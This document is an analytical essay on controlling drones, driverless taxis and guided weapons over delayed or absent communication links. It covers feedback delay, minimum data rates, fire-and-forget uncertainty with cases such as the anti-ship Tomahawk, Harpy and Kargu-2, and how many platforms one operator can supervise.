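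Black had three people stack blocks, move a peg from one hole to another, and lower a plate over a peg, each in an easy and a hard version. In the hard version of the peg task, a half-inch peg had to enter a hole an eighth of an inch wider. The subjects could do every task by moving and waiting, and completion time again rose linearly with the number of waits. Delay also consistently increased the share of time spent on final positioning, as MacKenzie and Ware later found with the mouse. Three subjects is a small sample, but the pattern has now appeared with three quite different devices.

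Moving and then waiting for feedback works only with something that stays still during each wait, such as a block on a table or a ground vehicle that can stop on a quiet road. An aircraft on final approach can't stop while its pilot waits for the delayed picture.

### A second crew at the airfield

For this reason, the American Predators and Reapers long flew with two crews. A crew at the airfield flew the takeoff by direct radio, then handed the aircraft to a second crew, which might be on another continent and flew the mission by satellite. The airfield crew took control back for the landing. A radio signal travels 50 kilometres in about a sixth of a millisecond, so the only delay that mattered to the airfield crew came from cameras and computers. Over the satellite link, equipment and relays on the ground often pushed the total delay to a second or more.

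Using local crews was expensive because every airfield needed its own pilots and control station. Every flight also included at least two handovers, which are hazardous, as the Altair's misplaced fuel switch showed. Local crews avoid satellite delay, but that is only one cause of landing accidents, and the Army's and Navy's external pilots had trouble landing even without it.

Automatic landing removes the pilot from the fast loop. Instruments on the aircraft measure its height, position and sink rate many times a second, and an onboard computer moves the controls within hundredths of a second. The Army adopted it for the Gray Eagle, a close relative of the Predator. Reapers later received it too, and crews have since launched and landed them over satellite links, which lets the aircraft use airfields without local pilots.

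The remote pilot still decides whether the landing should go ahead, and delay still affects that decision. Suppose a truck drives onto the runway while the aircraft approaches at 40 metres a second. If the picture takes half a second to arrive, the pilot one second to react and the command half a second to return, the aircraft flies 80 metres before it begins to climb away. The pilot's last useful chance to call off the landing comes one second earlier than it would in a cockpit, because of the delay in each direction. Automatic landing also depends on the instruments being right. The Fire Scout that switched off its engine in the air had a control loop that responded promptly, but its altimeter reading was wrong.

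### How few bits are enough

Feedback can arrive late, and it can also be too sparse to keep a vehicle steady. A theorem in control theory gives the exact minimum amount needed.

Take a deviation that grows in proportion to its own size, as the lean of a broom balanced on a palm does. If it grows at rate r, it doubles every (ln 2)/r seconds. Sekhar Tatikonda and Sanjoy Mitter, and separately Girish Nair and Robin Evans, proved what is now called the data-rate theorem. A controller at the far end of a digital link can keep such a deviation within bounds only if the link carries more than

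r / ln 2 bits per second

The controller needs one bit of feedback for every doubling of the deviation. It can locate the deviation only within a range, and that range doubles while the controller waits. One bit, indicating the left or right half of the range, cuts it back to its previous size. With fewer bits than doublings, the range grows without limit, however well the controller is designed. If several independent deviations grow at once, the required bit rates add up.

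If an aircraft has no stabiliser and its nose's deviation doubles every half second, its r is about 1.4 per second, and stabilising it takes a little more than two bits of feedback a second. A ground vehicle's three-megabit-per-second video link carries about 1.5 million times that. Almost any platform that sends back live video therefore supplies far more data than the minimum needed for stable control.

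The minimum data rate is more informative about platforms that report rarely, but meeting it guarantees little. Suppose a vehicle sends a 100-bit report every ten minutes, or a sixth of a bit per second, and its deviation doubles every ten seconds, which requires only a tenth of a bit per second. The vehicle exceeds the minimum, so its deviation can be kept bounded in the mathematical sense. But the deviation doubles 60 times between reports, so an error of one millimetre would grow to about a tenth of a light-year before the next report allowed a correction.

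These absurd results follow from the theorem's assumptions. The theorem assumes that the vehicle's motion follows the same simple linear equation however far it strays, that this equation is known exactly at both ends of the link, and that the controller can apply any force. It also assumes that every bit arrives uncorrupted and is used to describe the deviation in the most efficient code possible. A constant, known delay does not change the minimum rate, although the deviation grows further before each correction.

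A human operator meets none of these conditions. Nearly all the bits in a video feed describe how the ground looks, and the operator has to judge the deviation by eye. People are also limited in how quickly they can act on what they see. MacKenzie and Ware combined their subjects' speed and accuracy in pointing at targets into a single rate, which fell from 4.3 bits a second with almost no lag to 2.3 with a lag of 225 milliseconds. Pointing differs from balancing a vehicle, so the comparison with the theorem is loose, but it suggests that a person using a video link handles far fewer bits per second than the radio carries, and that delay lowers the person's rate further.

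Delay limits control in a way that more bandwidth cannot fix. If an operator corrects in proportion to the error on the screen, a growing deviation is controllable only when its growth rate r multiplied by the total delay T is less than 1. For the aircraft without a stabiliser, the total delay must stay under about 0.72 seconds. A human delay of 0.25 seconds and a satellite delay of 0.5 seconds add up to 0.75 seconds, so the pilot would lose the aircraft even over a link with a million times the necessary bandwidth. Responding to the trend as well as the error allows a slightly longer delay, but not enough to make this a desirable way to fly.

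### Prediction, stabilisation and waypoints

A predictive display compensates for the delay at the operator's end. A computer beside the operator simulates how the vehicle will respond to each command and immediately draws the result over the delayed video, perhaps as an outline of the truck ahead of where the camera shows it. The operator steers the outline, so as long as the simulation is accurate, only the human delay remains in that loop, and the usable correction speed returns to roughly what it would be without the communication delay.

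The simulation can include only the data available to the computer. If the truck is moving at ten metres a second and the video is one second old, the outline appears ten metres ahead of the truck's position in the video. If the tracks slip in mud and the truck covers five percent less ground than expected, the outline is half a metre off. A child who stepped into the road half a second ago appears in neither the video nor the prediction. The display therefore helps with errors caused by the operator's own commands, but does little about gusts or other people. A varying delay makes the display less accurate still, because the computer can't determine how far ahead to draw the outline.

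Delay is especially hard to handle when a remote arm sends contact forces back to the operator's controls. A late force pushes the operator's hand, and the controls send that movement to the arm as a new command. *Stability and Transparency in Mixed Reality Bilateral Human Teleoperation* (2024) notes that even a small delay can make such a system unstable. One solution is again a local model, which lets the operator feel a simulated surface immediately instead of the real one late. Another is a controller designed for the worst case. *Robust Immersive Bilateral Teleoperation of Beyond-Human-Scale Systems with Enhanced Transparency* (2025) derives a condition that guarantees stability under any delay for machines much larger than their operators. This prevents growing oscillations, but the operator still feels an obstacle only after the arm has hit it.

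Onboard stabilisation moves the fastest control loop to the vehicle. For the aircraft whose nose wanders, an autopilot with a delay of 0.02 seconds reduces r·T from 1.04 to 0.03. The remote pilot then controls only slower changes, such as those in heading and height, where a second's delay is tolerable. This is the most dependable of the three remedies because it relies only on the vehicle's own sensors and controls, though these can fail. An autopilot can also mask a developing fault. As ice builds up, for instance, it can add more and more control movement without the pilot noticing, until it has none left to add.

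Waypoint commands go further and leave the path between two points to the vehicle. If a leg takes five minutes, a one-second delay in the order to start it is trivial. The operator now specifies places instead of making control movements. Chen and colleagues observe that in supervisory control generally, the need to step in depends on how good the instructions were. But the instructions are based on the scene as it was when the operator gave them, and a bridge that was open at the start of the leg may be closed by the end.

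The vehicle also has to detect when it needs help, and then wait for it. Koopman's *Remote Assistants for Autonomous Vehicles* cites an accident in which a pedestrian was trapped beneath a driverless taxi run by Cruise. The taxi sent a crash alert to its remote centre, but it misclassified the type of crash and began to pull over without waiting for an answer, dragging the person along. A faster link could have helped only if the answer had arrived before the car moved.

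### The traffic light that had changed

Driverless taxis are now the best public example of people advising vehicles over delayed links. Missy Cummings, a former Navy fighter pilot and now a robotics professor at George Mason University, studied drone crews in their trailers as a doctoral student. In a conversation published by the Carnegie Council (2021), she compared remote control of a car to adding an extension cord and said that American drone operations had underscored the problems "in blood". In March 2026 she argued in IEEE Spectrum that taxi companies were repeating the military's early mistakes, as Axios reported in *What self-driving cars can learn from military drones*.

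One of Cummings's examples is a Waymo car that a remote worker told to turn left because the traffic light was yellow in the video. The light on the street had already turned red. Some of Waymo's remote assistants work in the Philippines, and Cummings recommends that they work closer to the cars.

Distance matters here, but probably less than the example suggests. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports a median delay of about 150 milliseconds each way for centres in the United States and 250 for those abroad. Suppose that a yellow light lasts four seconds, that the assistant acts on a picture from a random moment within it, and that reading the scene and answering takes a second and a half. The light will have turned red before the answer arrives in 50 percent of cases if the assistant is abroad, and in 45 percent if the assistant is in the United States. Most of the delay in both cases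 is the time the person takes to read the scene and answer, which does not depend on distance.

The other companies' figures vary widely. Senator Edward Markey asked seven companies about their remote staff, and his office's report, *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026), gives average one-way delays from 100 to 300 milliseconds. May Mobility gave a worst case of 500 milliseconds. At Motional, pictures take 300 milliseconds to reach the remote assistant, and instructions take 80 milliseconds to reach the car. Aurora and Tesla gave no figures, although Tesla said that its staff can drive a car remotely at up to ten miles an hour. The report cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. According to the report, no equivalent threshold exists for remote advice. Markey has announced legislation to set standards for this delay.

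A delay threshold for remote driving would be a poor guide to remote advice in any case. A car that stops to ask a question alternates between moving and waiting, so its stability doesn't depend on the delay. It does need protection against advice that is out of date by the time the car acts on it. According to Motional's letter to Senator Markey, which his office published, the car checks its surroundings again when it carries out a suggestion and does not proceed if it detects something in the way. Waymo likewise says that its cars can reject advice. Letting the car check and reject advice is the right remedy for the yellow light, because the car can see the signal better than anyone watching a video of it.

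Remote assistance works less well when the car asks about something it cannot judge itself. On January 12, 2026, a Waymo car in Austin, Texas, stopped for a school bus that was picking up children. According to the preliminary account in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), by the US National Transportation Safety Board, the car asked a remote assistant in Michigan whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered no, and the car drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out. Markey's report raises the possibility that a slow connection was to blame. The board has not yet determined a cause, but delay is an unlikely one. The car had stopped for the bus and the arms were still out when it left, so a picture a second or two old should have shown much the same scene. The assistant's answer was wrong, and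 the car had little to check it against, since it had asked because it was unsure.

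## Fire-and-forget: how uncertainty about the situation grows after release

An operator using a slow link still receives updates and, knowing that they are a second old, can allow for the delay. After a fire-and-forget release, the operator receives no updates and can send no commands, so the information on which the attack was based gets older until the weapon arrives.

Some writers use "fire-and-forget" more broadly. In *An Introduction to Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, Scharre and Horowitz (2015) apply it to guided weapons that cannot be recalled or retargeted in flight, whether or not anyone is still watching them. Robert Work, a former US deputy secretary of defence, includes laser-guided weapons in *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities* (2021), although somebody usually has to hold the laser on the target until the weapon hits. The narrow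 sense is more useful for discussing control, because it covers only cases where the operator gets no feedback and can send no commands after release.

Several arrangements resemble fire-and-forget but differ in what the operator can still learn, change or choose.

| Arrangement | What the operator learns after release | What the operator can still change | Who or what picks the target | Example |
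|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delayed control | Everything the sensors send, late | Almost everything, late | The operator | Reaper flown by satellite |
| In-flight updates | Reports from other sources | The destination | The operator | Block IV Tomahawk cruise missile |
| Loitering with an abort option | Live video | The target, and whether to attack | The operator | Harop |
| Fire-and-forget, homing | Nothing | Nothing | The operator, before release | HARM anti-radar missile |
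| Fire-and-forget, searching | Nothing | Nothing | The weapon, from a class the operator has set | Harpy |

An operator can be equally cut off from a homing missile and a searching weapon after release, but whoever fires a homing missile has already chosen its target. Scharre and Horowitz compare two weapons that attack radars. The American HARM flies at most 90 kilometres at more than 1,200 kilometres an hour, so it is in the air for about four and a half minutes and is useful only if the crew fires it at a known radar. The Israeli Harpy can fly 500 kilometres at up to 185 kilometres an hour, which gives it at least 2.7 hours to circle over an area and wait for a radar to switch on. Its endurance allows an operator to release it without a particular radar in mind, and its seeker need not be any more sophisticated than the HARM's.

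Crews also use the short reach of homing weapons as a form of control. A fighter pilot who fires a missile beyond visual range tries to ensure that only the intended aircraft are in front of the seeker when it switches on. Lipton (2023) reported in the New York Times that Scharre has compared homing munitions to a police dog sent after a suspect. A dog handler has more control, however, because he can usually call the dog off.

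### The argument and its premises

Situation uncertainty is the range of situations that could now be true, given what was last known. The argument that fire-and-forget increases it, and with it the risk of a wrong attack, has four premises:

1. Whether an attack is right depends on the facts when it takes effect.
2. The operator's knowledge of those facts dates from release or earlier.
3. The facts can change in between.
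4. No feedback corrects the operator's picture.

If all four conditions hold, an operator can release a weapon based on an accurate understanding of the situation that is no longer accurate when the weapon strikes. This becomes more likely with a longer flight and a larger area in which the weapon might strike.

The facts at impact determine whether an attack hits the right thing, but not whether the operator is to blame. Devitt (2021), in *Normative Epistemology for Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*, observes that for most of the history of long-range weapons, people have accepted harm from a change after launch as terrible but not immoral, because whoever fired had done their best with what they knew. If a child walks into a building while the missile is on its way, the operator may be blameless, but only if the change was hard to foresee. Someone who launches a missile at dawn towards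 a shopping street two hours' flight away knows that the street will not be empty when the missile arrives. The operator therefore has to judge what the situation will be at impact, using the picture on the screen only as evidence.

The operator's information often predates the release, because somebody had to collect it, check it and pass it on. But people can also forecast conditions at the target, and their forecasts may be good. A bridge will probably still be there in two hours, and a factory's night shift ends at six. Scharre and Horowitz note that some cruise missiles take several hours to arrive, and that commanders then rely on the nature of the target and a general estimate of the likely harm to civilians at that location.

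Some facts about a target change much faster than others. Weapons with long flights mostly go to fixed coordinates, since a moving target would be somewhere else by the time they arrived. But people can enter or leave a building during the flight, so the information that matters most to civilians is often the first to go out of date.

By definition, a fire-and-forget weapon gives its operator no feedback after release, but this can obscure the fact that the operator also loses any means to intervene. Suppose a scout drone shows a bus pulling up at the target while the missile is still ten minutes away. The operator now knows about the bus but cannot abort the strike. When an army has other ways to observe the target, losing the ability to abort matters more than losing feedback from the missile.

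### A ship and a doorway

Take a ship last seen at a known point, which can sail in any direction at up to 15 knots. After a time t it is somewhere inside a circle whose radius is its top speed v multiplied by t, so the area of the circle is πv²t². If other vessels lie at random with a density of ρ per square nautical mile, the chance that at least one of them is also inside is

1 − exp(−ρπv²t²)

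The figures below are for a density of 0.02 other vessels per square nautical mile, or one per 50 square nautical miles. The last column gives the chance of picking the right ship at random from all those in the circle.

| Minutes since the sighting | Area, square nautical miles | At least one other vessel inside | Random pick is the right ship |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.8 | 3.5% | 98% |
| 10 | 20 | 32% | 83% |
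| 30 | 177 | 97% | 27% |
| 60 | 707 | over 99.9% | 7% |

A half-hour flight lasts ten times as long as a three-minute one, so the area the ship could have reached is a hundred times larger. Every area would be four times as large for a warship that can do 30 knots. If the operator knows the ship's heading to within 30 degrees either way, the area after half an hour shrinks to a sixth, and the chance of another vessel inside it falls to about 45 percent. Ships bunch in shipping lanes, so the average density can badly understate or overstate the risk at a particular spot.

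A fixed target stays in place, but people can still arrive there. Suppose an operator sees an empty doorway, and people enter independently of one another, on average once every 20 minutes. The chance that someone enters within t minutes is 1 − exp(−t/20). The table also gives the chance that someone is inside at time t, if visitors stay ten minutes on average.

| Time since the last look | Someone has entered | Someone is inside now |
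|---|---|---|
| 30 seconds | 2.5% | 2.4% |
| 5 minutes | 22% | 18% |
| 20 minutes | 63% | 35% |
| 2 hours | over 99% | 39% |

After two hours somebody has almost certainly been inside, but most visitors have left again. The chance that someone is inside levels off at 39 percent, which is what the operator should have assumed about such a place without looking. The uncertainty therefore grows only until the last look is worthless, after which only general knowledge of the place is useful. In this example, the uncertainty is no greater when a weapon arrives after a day than when it arrives after two hours.

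### The long-range Tomahawk

The US Navy faced the ship problem with the Tomahawk Anti-Ship Missile, which entered service on surface ships in 1982 and on submarines in 1983, according to the U.S. Naval Institute. The missile steered by inertial navigation, which works out position from the missile's own movements, and used a radar seeker at the end of its flight. Its range was about 250 nautical miles, and at roughly 480 knots it took about half an hour to fly that far.

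The position report the missile started from was already old at launch. Naval Gazing's *Tomahawk Part 2* (2020), a post on a naval history blog, describes how the Navy combined satellites, patrol aircraft and radio direction-finders into one picture of ocean traffic. This cut the delay between sensor and firing ship from several hours in the early 1970s to usually less than an hour. If a report was half an hour old at launch and the flight took another half hour, the last row of the ship table applies, even for a target that could do only 15 knots.

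The designers dealt with this uncertainty by making the missile search for its target. Work explains that if the missile found nothing at the target's expected position, it flew a radar search pattern over the area the ship could have reached at full speed since launch. Searching used fuel, so the effective range was 250 nautical miles instead of the 450 the missile could have flown in a straight line. A receiver could also detect the kind of radar the intended ship carried, but only if that ship had its radar on.

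In 1981 GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, reported in *Issues Affecting the Navy's Antiship Cruise Missile Programs* that tests and exercises in 1978 had found the Navy's ability to detect, classify and target ships beyond the horizon seriously limited. Identification was especially weak. In a simulation from the 1980s that Naval Gazing describes, 139 missiles produced 17 hits on the intended ship, 53 on other enemy ships and eight on neutral ones. The remaining 61 presumably hit nothing. The Navy had wanted 90 percent to hit the intended target, but only 12 percent did. The figures are second-hand but believable, and the pattern makes sense because warships sail with escorts, so the nearest wrong ship is more often another enemy than a passing merchant vessel.

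The Navy never fired the missile in combat. It retired the type in the 1990s and converted the missiles to attack targets on land. Situation uncertainty was not clearly the reason for the retirement, because the Soviet fleet the missile was meant to sink was disappearing at the same time.

The cancelled American Low-Cost Autonomous Attack System is better evidence that military leaders took the problem seriously. Engineers developed it after the 1991 Gulf War to hunt mobile missile launchers. It could fly up to 70 miles and search 62 square miles for anything that matched its library of targets. The tests succeeded, but according to Work, Pentagon leaders refused to field it because they thought the risk of hitting the wrong thing was too high, especially with a larger search area or a longer mission. A data link could have solved the problem, but it would have cost more and added a vulnerability.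 Work tells the story to show that the Pentagon is careful, so his account isn't disinterested, but the reason he gives is what we would expect if uncertainty grows after release.

### Restoring the operator's part

Britain's Brimstone missile moved from fire-and-forget towards more human involvement. The Royal Air Force (RAF) introduced it in 2005 to attack columns of tanks. Its millimetre-wave radar seeker could pick out armoured vehicles on its own, so a crew could launch several missiles towards an area and leave. In Afghanistan there were no enemy tank columns. A crew might need to hit one pickup truck among several, and only a person with some knowledge of the situation could tell which. In 2008 the RAF brought in a dual-mode version that added a laser seeker. The operator, or someone on the ground, marks the target with a laser and can move the spot or switch it off if the situation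 changes.

The change had more to do with what the radar could not show, mainly who was in the truck, than with long flights. A Brimstone launched from a few kilometres away arrives in well under a minute, so the radar's picture was still fresh. The missile can also use both seekers together, with the radar taking over for the final approach, so how late the operator can intervene depends on the mode.

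The Harpy and its successor, the Harop, differ in much the same way. *Loitering Munitions and Unpredictability* (Bode and Watts, 2023) describes both in detail, using material published by the manufacturer, Israel Aerospace Industries, and the defence press. Before launch, the Harpy's operator sets an area and the radar frequencies to attack. The weapon flies there, circles, and dives on a radar that matches. If the radar goes silent, the Harpy can break off and resume circling. The company advertises an endurance of nine hours and developed a data link for the weapon in the early 2000s. The known buyers are China, India, South Korea and Turkey, but it remains unclear whether any buyer has used the Harpy without supervision.

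The Harop, which the company unveiled in 2009, adds a camera and a two-way link. It flies by itself to a holding area, where the operator directs it towards a target, inspects the target on video and orders the attack. The operator can call off the dive and try again with the same weapon. The Harpy's operator decides only where to send the weapon.

The Harop also shows that situation uncertainty should be measured from the last moment the operator can see and still abort until impact, rather than by time in the air. The Harop may circle for hours, but while the link holds, this interval lasts only seconds.

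### The Taiwanese launch of July 2016

On July 1, 2016, a Taiwanese patrol ship docked at Kaohsiung mistakenly fired a live supersonic Hsiung Feng III anti-ship missile while its crew prepared for an exercise. A defence ministry source told Defense News (2016) that an enlisted sailor had switched from simulation to combat mode and given the missile a simulated target 40 nautical miles away. The missile flew about 75 kilometres, according to DW's *Taiwan admits accidental missile launch* (2016), and went through a fishing boat, killing the captain and injuring three others. The navy's chief of staff said the missile came down more than two minutes after launch, according to Central News Agency's *Accidental firing of missile likely due to human error* (2016).

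The ministry's investigation later found that the petty officer in charge of firing had set two missiles to combat mode (Central News Agency, 2016). According to Chen's *MND explains cause of missile incident*, the investigation also blamed a series of procedural violations, and the navy's chief of staff pointed to a lack of clear instructions.

In this accident, the crew already misunderstood the situation at launch because they thought they were running a simulation. Growing uncertainty after launch explains almost none of what happened. A boat doing 15 knots covers half a nautical mile in two minutes, so the sea around the supposed target had barely changed.

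The case is still relevant to fire-and-forget because feedback and recall can also correct errors already present at release. People on a ship in port notice a missile leaving it, and two minutes is long enough for one of them to press an abort button, if the weapon has one. The usual argument about outdated information covers only mistakes that arise after release, so it understates what an operator gives up.

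### Loitering munitions and the Kargu-2

In 2015 Scharre and Horowitz found only one loitering munition in operation, the Harpy. They reserved the term for weapons that search for their own targets. Most writers now apply it to any expendable aircraft that circles before it attacks, including many that an operator supervises throughout. This broader definition covers far more weapons.

Bode and Watts catalogued 24 loitering munitions that at least 16 states had acquired, and examined their use in Libya, in the 2020 Nagorno-Karabakh war and in Ukraine. They wanted to know how automation had changed human control over particular attacks. Manufacturers advertise most of these weapons as having a human in the loop, meaning a person checks the target on video and approves the strike. Many also advertise an abort option. But Bode and Watts found that some of the weapons appear to have a latent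 ability to find and attack targets without approval. Fourteen of the 24 are for use against people, and manufacturers advertise 18 for use in towns and cities. The weapons meant for attacking people and armour can stay airborne for 15 minutes to six hours and have ranges of 5 to 50 kilometres.

A circle with a radius of 50 kilometres covers about 7,850 square kilometres, a hundred times the area of one with a radius of 5 kilometres. Bode and Watts argue that a strike could occur anywhere within such an area, and that this gives loitering munitions effects comparable to those of inaccurate explosive weapons. This argument is persuasive for a weapon released to search by itself. If an operator has to approve each strike, the area is where the operator might choose to attack, which is a different kind of uncertainty. Bode and Watts reply that approval can be nominal. A soldier under fire near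 the front may trust whatever the system marks as a target, or may not know enough about the place to judge the target.

Their sample is a selection of well-documented weapons, so 14 out of 24 is not an estimate for loitering munitions in general. Much of the information comes from sales material, which may exaggerate the autonomy or the human control, depending on the customer. Bode and Watts acknowledge that the lack of public data limits what anyone can say about the control operators have in practice. The study is much better evidence of what these weapons could do after release than of how often anyone has let them do it. Its recommendations include legal limits on the duration and area of such attacks.

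The best-known claim that an autonomous weapon has hunted people without an operator's control concerns the Kargu-2, a small Turkish quadcopter that dives on its target and explodes. In March 2021 the UN Panel of Experts on Libya reported on the 2020 retreat of forces loyal to the commander Khalifa Haftar. The panel wrote that combat drones or "lethal autonomous weapons systems such as the STM Kargu-2" had hunted down the retreating troops and supply convoys. It added that the autonomous systems were programmed to attack without needing a data connection to the operator, a capability it called "fire, forget and find". News outlets ran headlines about the first drone to hunt people without orders.

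The report describes what the weapons could do and says that they took part in the fighting, but it identifies no particular attack in which a Kargu-2 found its target by itself, and no person killed in one. The same passage refers to remote engagement and also covers ordinary piloted drones. STM, the manufacturer, said that the drone cannot attack unless an operator presses a button. That seems at odds with the company's earlier advertising, which, as Bode and Watts note, offered machine-learning algorithms for strikes on fixed and moving targets. The cautious reading is that a weapon with some ability to search for its own targets was probably in Libya, but that no outsider has shown how its operators used it. Showing that would require a record of the commands and video from a particular flight.

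### Shells, sensors and short flights

Scharre and Horowitz point out that fire-and-forget has been normal since the sling and stone, and that the power to redirect a projectile in flight is very recent. A weapon is therefore not wrong merely because it cannot be recalled, but information about the target can still go out of date during the flight. Devitt offers a better test with the example of an archer, whose control depends on how long the arrow takes to land and what might happen in the meantime. An arrow is in the air for a few seconds and an artillery shell for perhaps a minute. On the figures for the doorway, the risk that someone has gone in within 30 seconds is 2.5 percent. A cruise missile that takes two hours cannot be recalled either, but by the time it arrives, its operator cannot tell from the last look who is inside.

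Guided weapons are also more accurate than older ones. Half the bombs that American aircraft dropped on Germany in the Second World War landed more than 3,300 feet (about a kilometre) from their targets. Work worries that a rule requiring supervision throughout every attack would push commanders back towards unguided weapons. A missile aimed at one building using outdated information can easily do less harm than an unguided bomb dropped using current information. Commanders have to weigh this gain in accuracy against the greater uncertainty, on long flights, about who will be at the target when the weapon arrives.

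Onboard sensors can reduce this uncertainty by observing the target again late in the flight. Devitt asks whether a missile should be able to abort by itself when a child walks into the building. If its sensors check the doorway five seconds before impact and can reliably recognise a person, the chance that someone enters unseen falls to about 0.4 percent, however long the flight has taken. For harms that a sensor can recognise, this may be better protection than a tired operator watching video.

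A missile's sensor gives new information to the missile, but without feedback the operator learns nothing from it. After launch, the missile can respond only to changes that someone anticipated and programmed it to handle. An anti-radar missile can measure whether a radar is still transmitting. A speaker in ChinaTalk's *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth* points out that the radar may be on top of a school or a hospital, which a seeker that detects only radio emissions cannot detect. A Hsiung Feng III hit a trawler despite having a radar seeker. An operator with live feedback might recognise a reason to stop that nobody had anticipated. A good sensor therefore reduces the chance of a wrong attack, but it doesn't give the operator any more control after release.

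Short flights over empty areas carry little uncertainty, so the argument that uncertainty grows after release barely applies to them. The American CBU-105, for example, scatters 40 small munitions over an area of about 1,500 by 500 feet, and each looks for an armoured vehicle. They attack within seconds of release. Work says that supervising each one would take 40 operators, and they would see hardly anything new. Even a long wait can be fairly safe in the right place. The CAPTOR, an American mine fielded in 1979, lay in deep water and released a torpedo when it detected a hostile submarine. It ignored surface ships, and friendly navies knew where the minefields were. The remaining risk was to neutral submarines, which the mine had to distinguish from hostile ones by their sound.

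The difficulty is knowing that an area is empty and will stay empty. In the ship example, a tenth of the traffic cuts the chance of another vessel in the circle to about 0.4 percent after three minutes, but the chance is still 30 percent after half an hour. Because the circle's area grows with the square of the time, a tenth of the traffic allows a flight only about three times as long for the same risk.

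## Interaction intensity: how often operator and platform must exchange information

Interaction intensity is how often operator and platform exchange information, and how much they exchange each time. It ranges from no exchange at all, for a fire-and-forget weapon after release, to many exchanges a second, for a drone and its pilot. Most uninhabited platforms fall in between.

Every task requires a certain interaction intensity. The communication link limits how high that intensity can be, and so does the operator's ability to sustain it for hours. Control is sound only if the required intensity is within both limits.

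If an underwater vehicle crossing a shipping lane faces a decision every ten minutes but surfaces to report only every six hours, its operator can take part in only one decision in 36, however attentive they are. Eight ground robots on an excellent radio link, each needing ten seconds of attention every minute, would together need 80 seconds a minute, more than one person can give. A second operator would solve the robots' problem, but the underwater vehicle needs a better link.

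The data-rate theorem gives the minimum rate at which operator and platform must exchange information to keep a vehicle steady. There is no such formula for choosing a route or recognising a school bus. The exchange these tasks require depends on how fast the surroundings change and how much the platform can handle alone. A vehicle that can drive around a fallen tree, for example, needs its operator less often than one that stops in front of it.

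### Attention demand and fan-out

Olsen and Goodrich's *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions* offers a simple measure of how much attention a platform needs from its operator. A robot's performance usually declines while nobody attends to it, and its neglect tolerance is how long that performance stays acceptable. The paper's example is a robot that travels in a given compass direction until it meets an obstacle, then waits. Its neglect tolerance is roughly the time to the next turn, or less if it drifts into a tree.

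Interaction effort is the work an operator does to direct a robot before leaving it alone again. It includes choosing which robot to attend to, working out its situation, planning what it should do next and turning that plan into commands. Most of this work is thinking, which is hard to time because someone staring at a screen may be planning a route or daydreaming. Olsen and Goodrich therefore suggest measuring effort indirectly, for instance by seeing how much mental arithmetic the operator can do at the same time.

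With both quantities in seconds,

attention demand = interaction effort / (interaction effort + neglect tolerance)

Attention demand is the share of the operator's time that one platform takes up. Its inverse, fan-out, is the number of similar platforms one operator can run at once. If a platform needs 10 seconds of the operator's effort and then operates unattended for 50, its attention demand is one sixth and its fan-out is six.

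Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, added waiting time to interaction effort. They meant the time platforms spend waiting for a busy or inattentive operator, but an operator watching a slow link also uses up attention. The table adds six seconds to each interaction for the operator's wait on the link.

| Interaction effort | Waiting for the link | Neglect tolerance | Platforms per operator |
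|---|---|---|---|
| 10 s | none | 50 s | 6 |
| 10 s | 6 s | 50 s | about 4 |
| 10 s | 6 s | 590 s | about 38 |
| 10 s | none | 590 s | 60 |

Operators lose this much time to the link only if they wait for it. They can use the six seconds to attend to another platform, but they have to work out the first platform's situation again when they return to it.

A high neglect tolerance does not always mean that a platform is capable. Olsen and Goodrich point out that slowing a robot down raises its tolerance, because it takes longer to reach the next place where it needs help. Tolerance also depends on the operator's trust, since people who do not trust the robot step in sooner.

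### Queues and unnoticed problems

An operator running six of the platforms in the table's first row would have no free time and could keep up only if their requests never overlapped, but real requests bunch together. If many platforms send requests at random times and each request takes ten seconds to handle, queueing theory gives an average wait of five seconds when the operator is busy 50 percent of the time, about 12 seconds at 70 percent, and 45 seconds at 90 percent. Cummings and Mitchell cite several studies in which performance fell significantly once operators were busy more than 70 percent of the time. To stay within that limit, the operator should have four of these platforms instead of six.

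A recent estimate from robot training has the same weakness. *Reverse to Advance* (2026) measured how long a person spent rescuing a single robot as it practised four manual tasks, then calculated the load from ten robots working at once. The person would be busy between 8.5 and 30.8 percent of the time, depending on the task. These figures are averages and, as the paper warns, set no limit on simultaneous alerts or waiting times. At the upper figure, if the robots get into trouble independently, roughly a quarter of those needing help would have to wait because the operator was already occupied. Waiting is tolerable for a robot arm that can pause, but much less so for an aircraft.

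Cummings and Mitchell tested how waiting affects the number of aircraft one operator can control. Twelve people each supervised four simulated aircraft attacking air defences, in two half-hour sessions with seven or 13 events that required a change of plan. Each group of three had a different level of software help, from a text table to a system that armed and fired by itself unless the operator objected within 30 seconds. When they included waiting, the predicted number of aircraft per operator fell by 36 to 67 percent.

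Operators' failure to notice that an aircraft needed them caused more of this waiting than queues did. These lapses averaged 264 seconds, compared with 35 seconds for queues. The researchers counted a lapse only when there was a problem and the operator was doing nothing, so operators were missing problems when they had time to deal with them. Even the group whose software fired automatically lost 36 percent of its predicted capacity. The group that did worst had software that highlighted upcoming busy periods and recommended ways to make them less busy. Its members became absorbed in perfecting the schedule and lost track of what the aircraft were doing. Each group had only three people, so the ranking of the software is weak evidence, but lapses caused more waiting than queues at both workloads.

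Crandall and Cummings (2007), in *Developing Performance Metrics for the Supervisory Control of Multiple Robots*, compared the fan-out formulas with how many robots people could actually use. In eight-minute sessions, twelve people sent two, four, six or eight simulated robots into a maze to fetch objects. To pick up each object, the operator had to find a city on a map, a stand-in for identifying something on video. Teams of six and eight robots fetched about the same number of objects, but larger teams had more robots still in the maze when time ran out. The best team size was between four and six robots.

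The table gives the average times they measured for each robot. The last column follows from the others and the number of robots.

| Robots | Receiving attention | Working alone | Waiting for the operator | Operator busy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 18 s | 22 s | 9 s | 74% |
| 4 | 17 s | 37 s | 27 s | 84% |
| 6 | 16 s | 45 s | 45 s | 90% |
| 8 | 16 s | 52 s | 68 s | 93% |

The simple formula gives a fan-out of 2.2 from the two-robot times and 4.3 from the eight-robot times. (The paper prints 2.45 for the lower figure, which does not match its own table.) The estimates differ because operators with only two robots often gave them new orders before they had finished the old ones, which made the robots' neglect tolerance look shorter than it was. Including waiting time makes the formula more consistent, but its estimates are far too low, at fewer than two robots in every case. This is probably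 because the operator is often busy with one robot while another waits, so the formula counts the same time twice.

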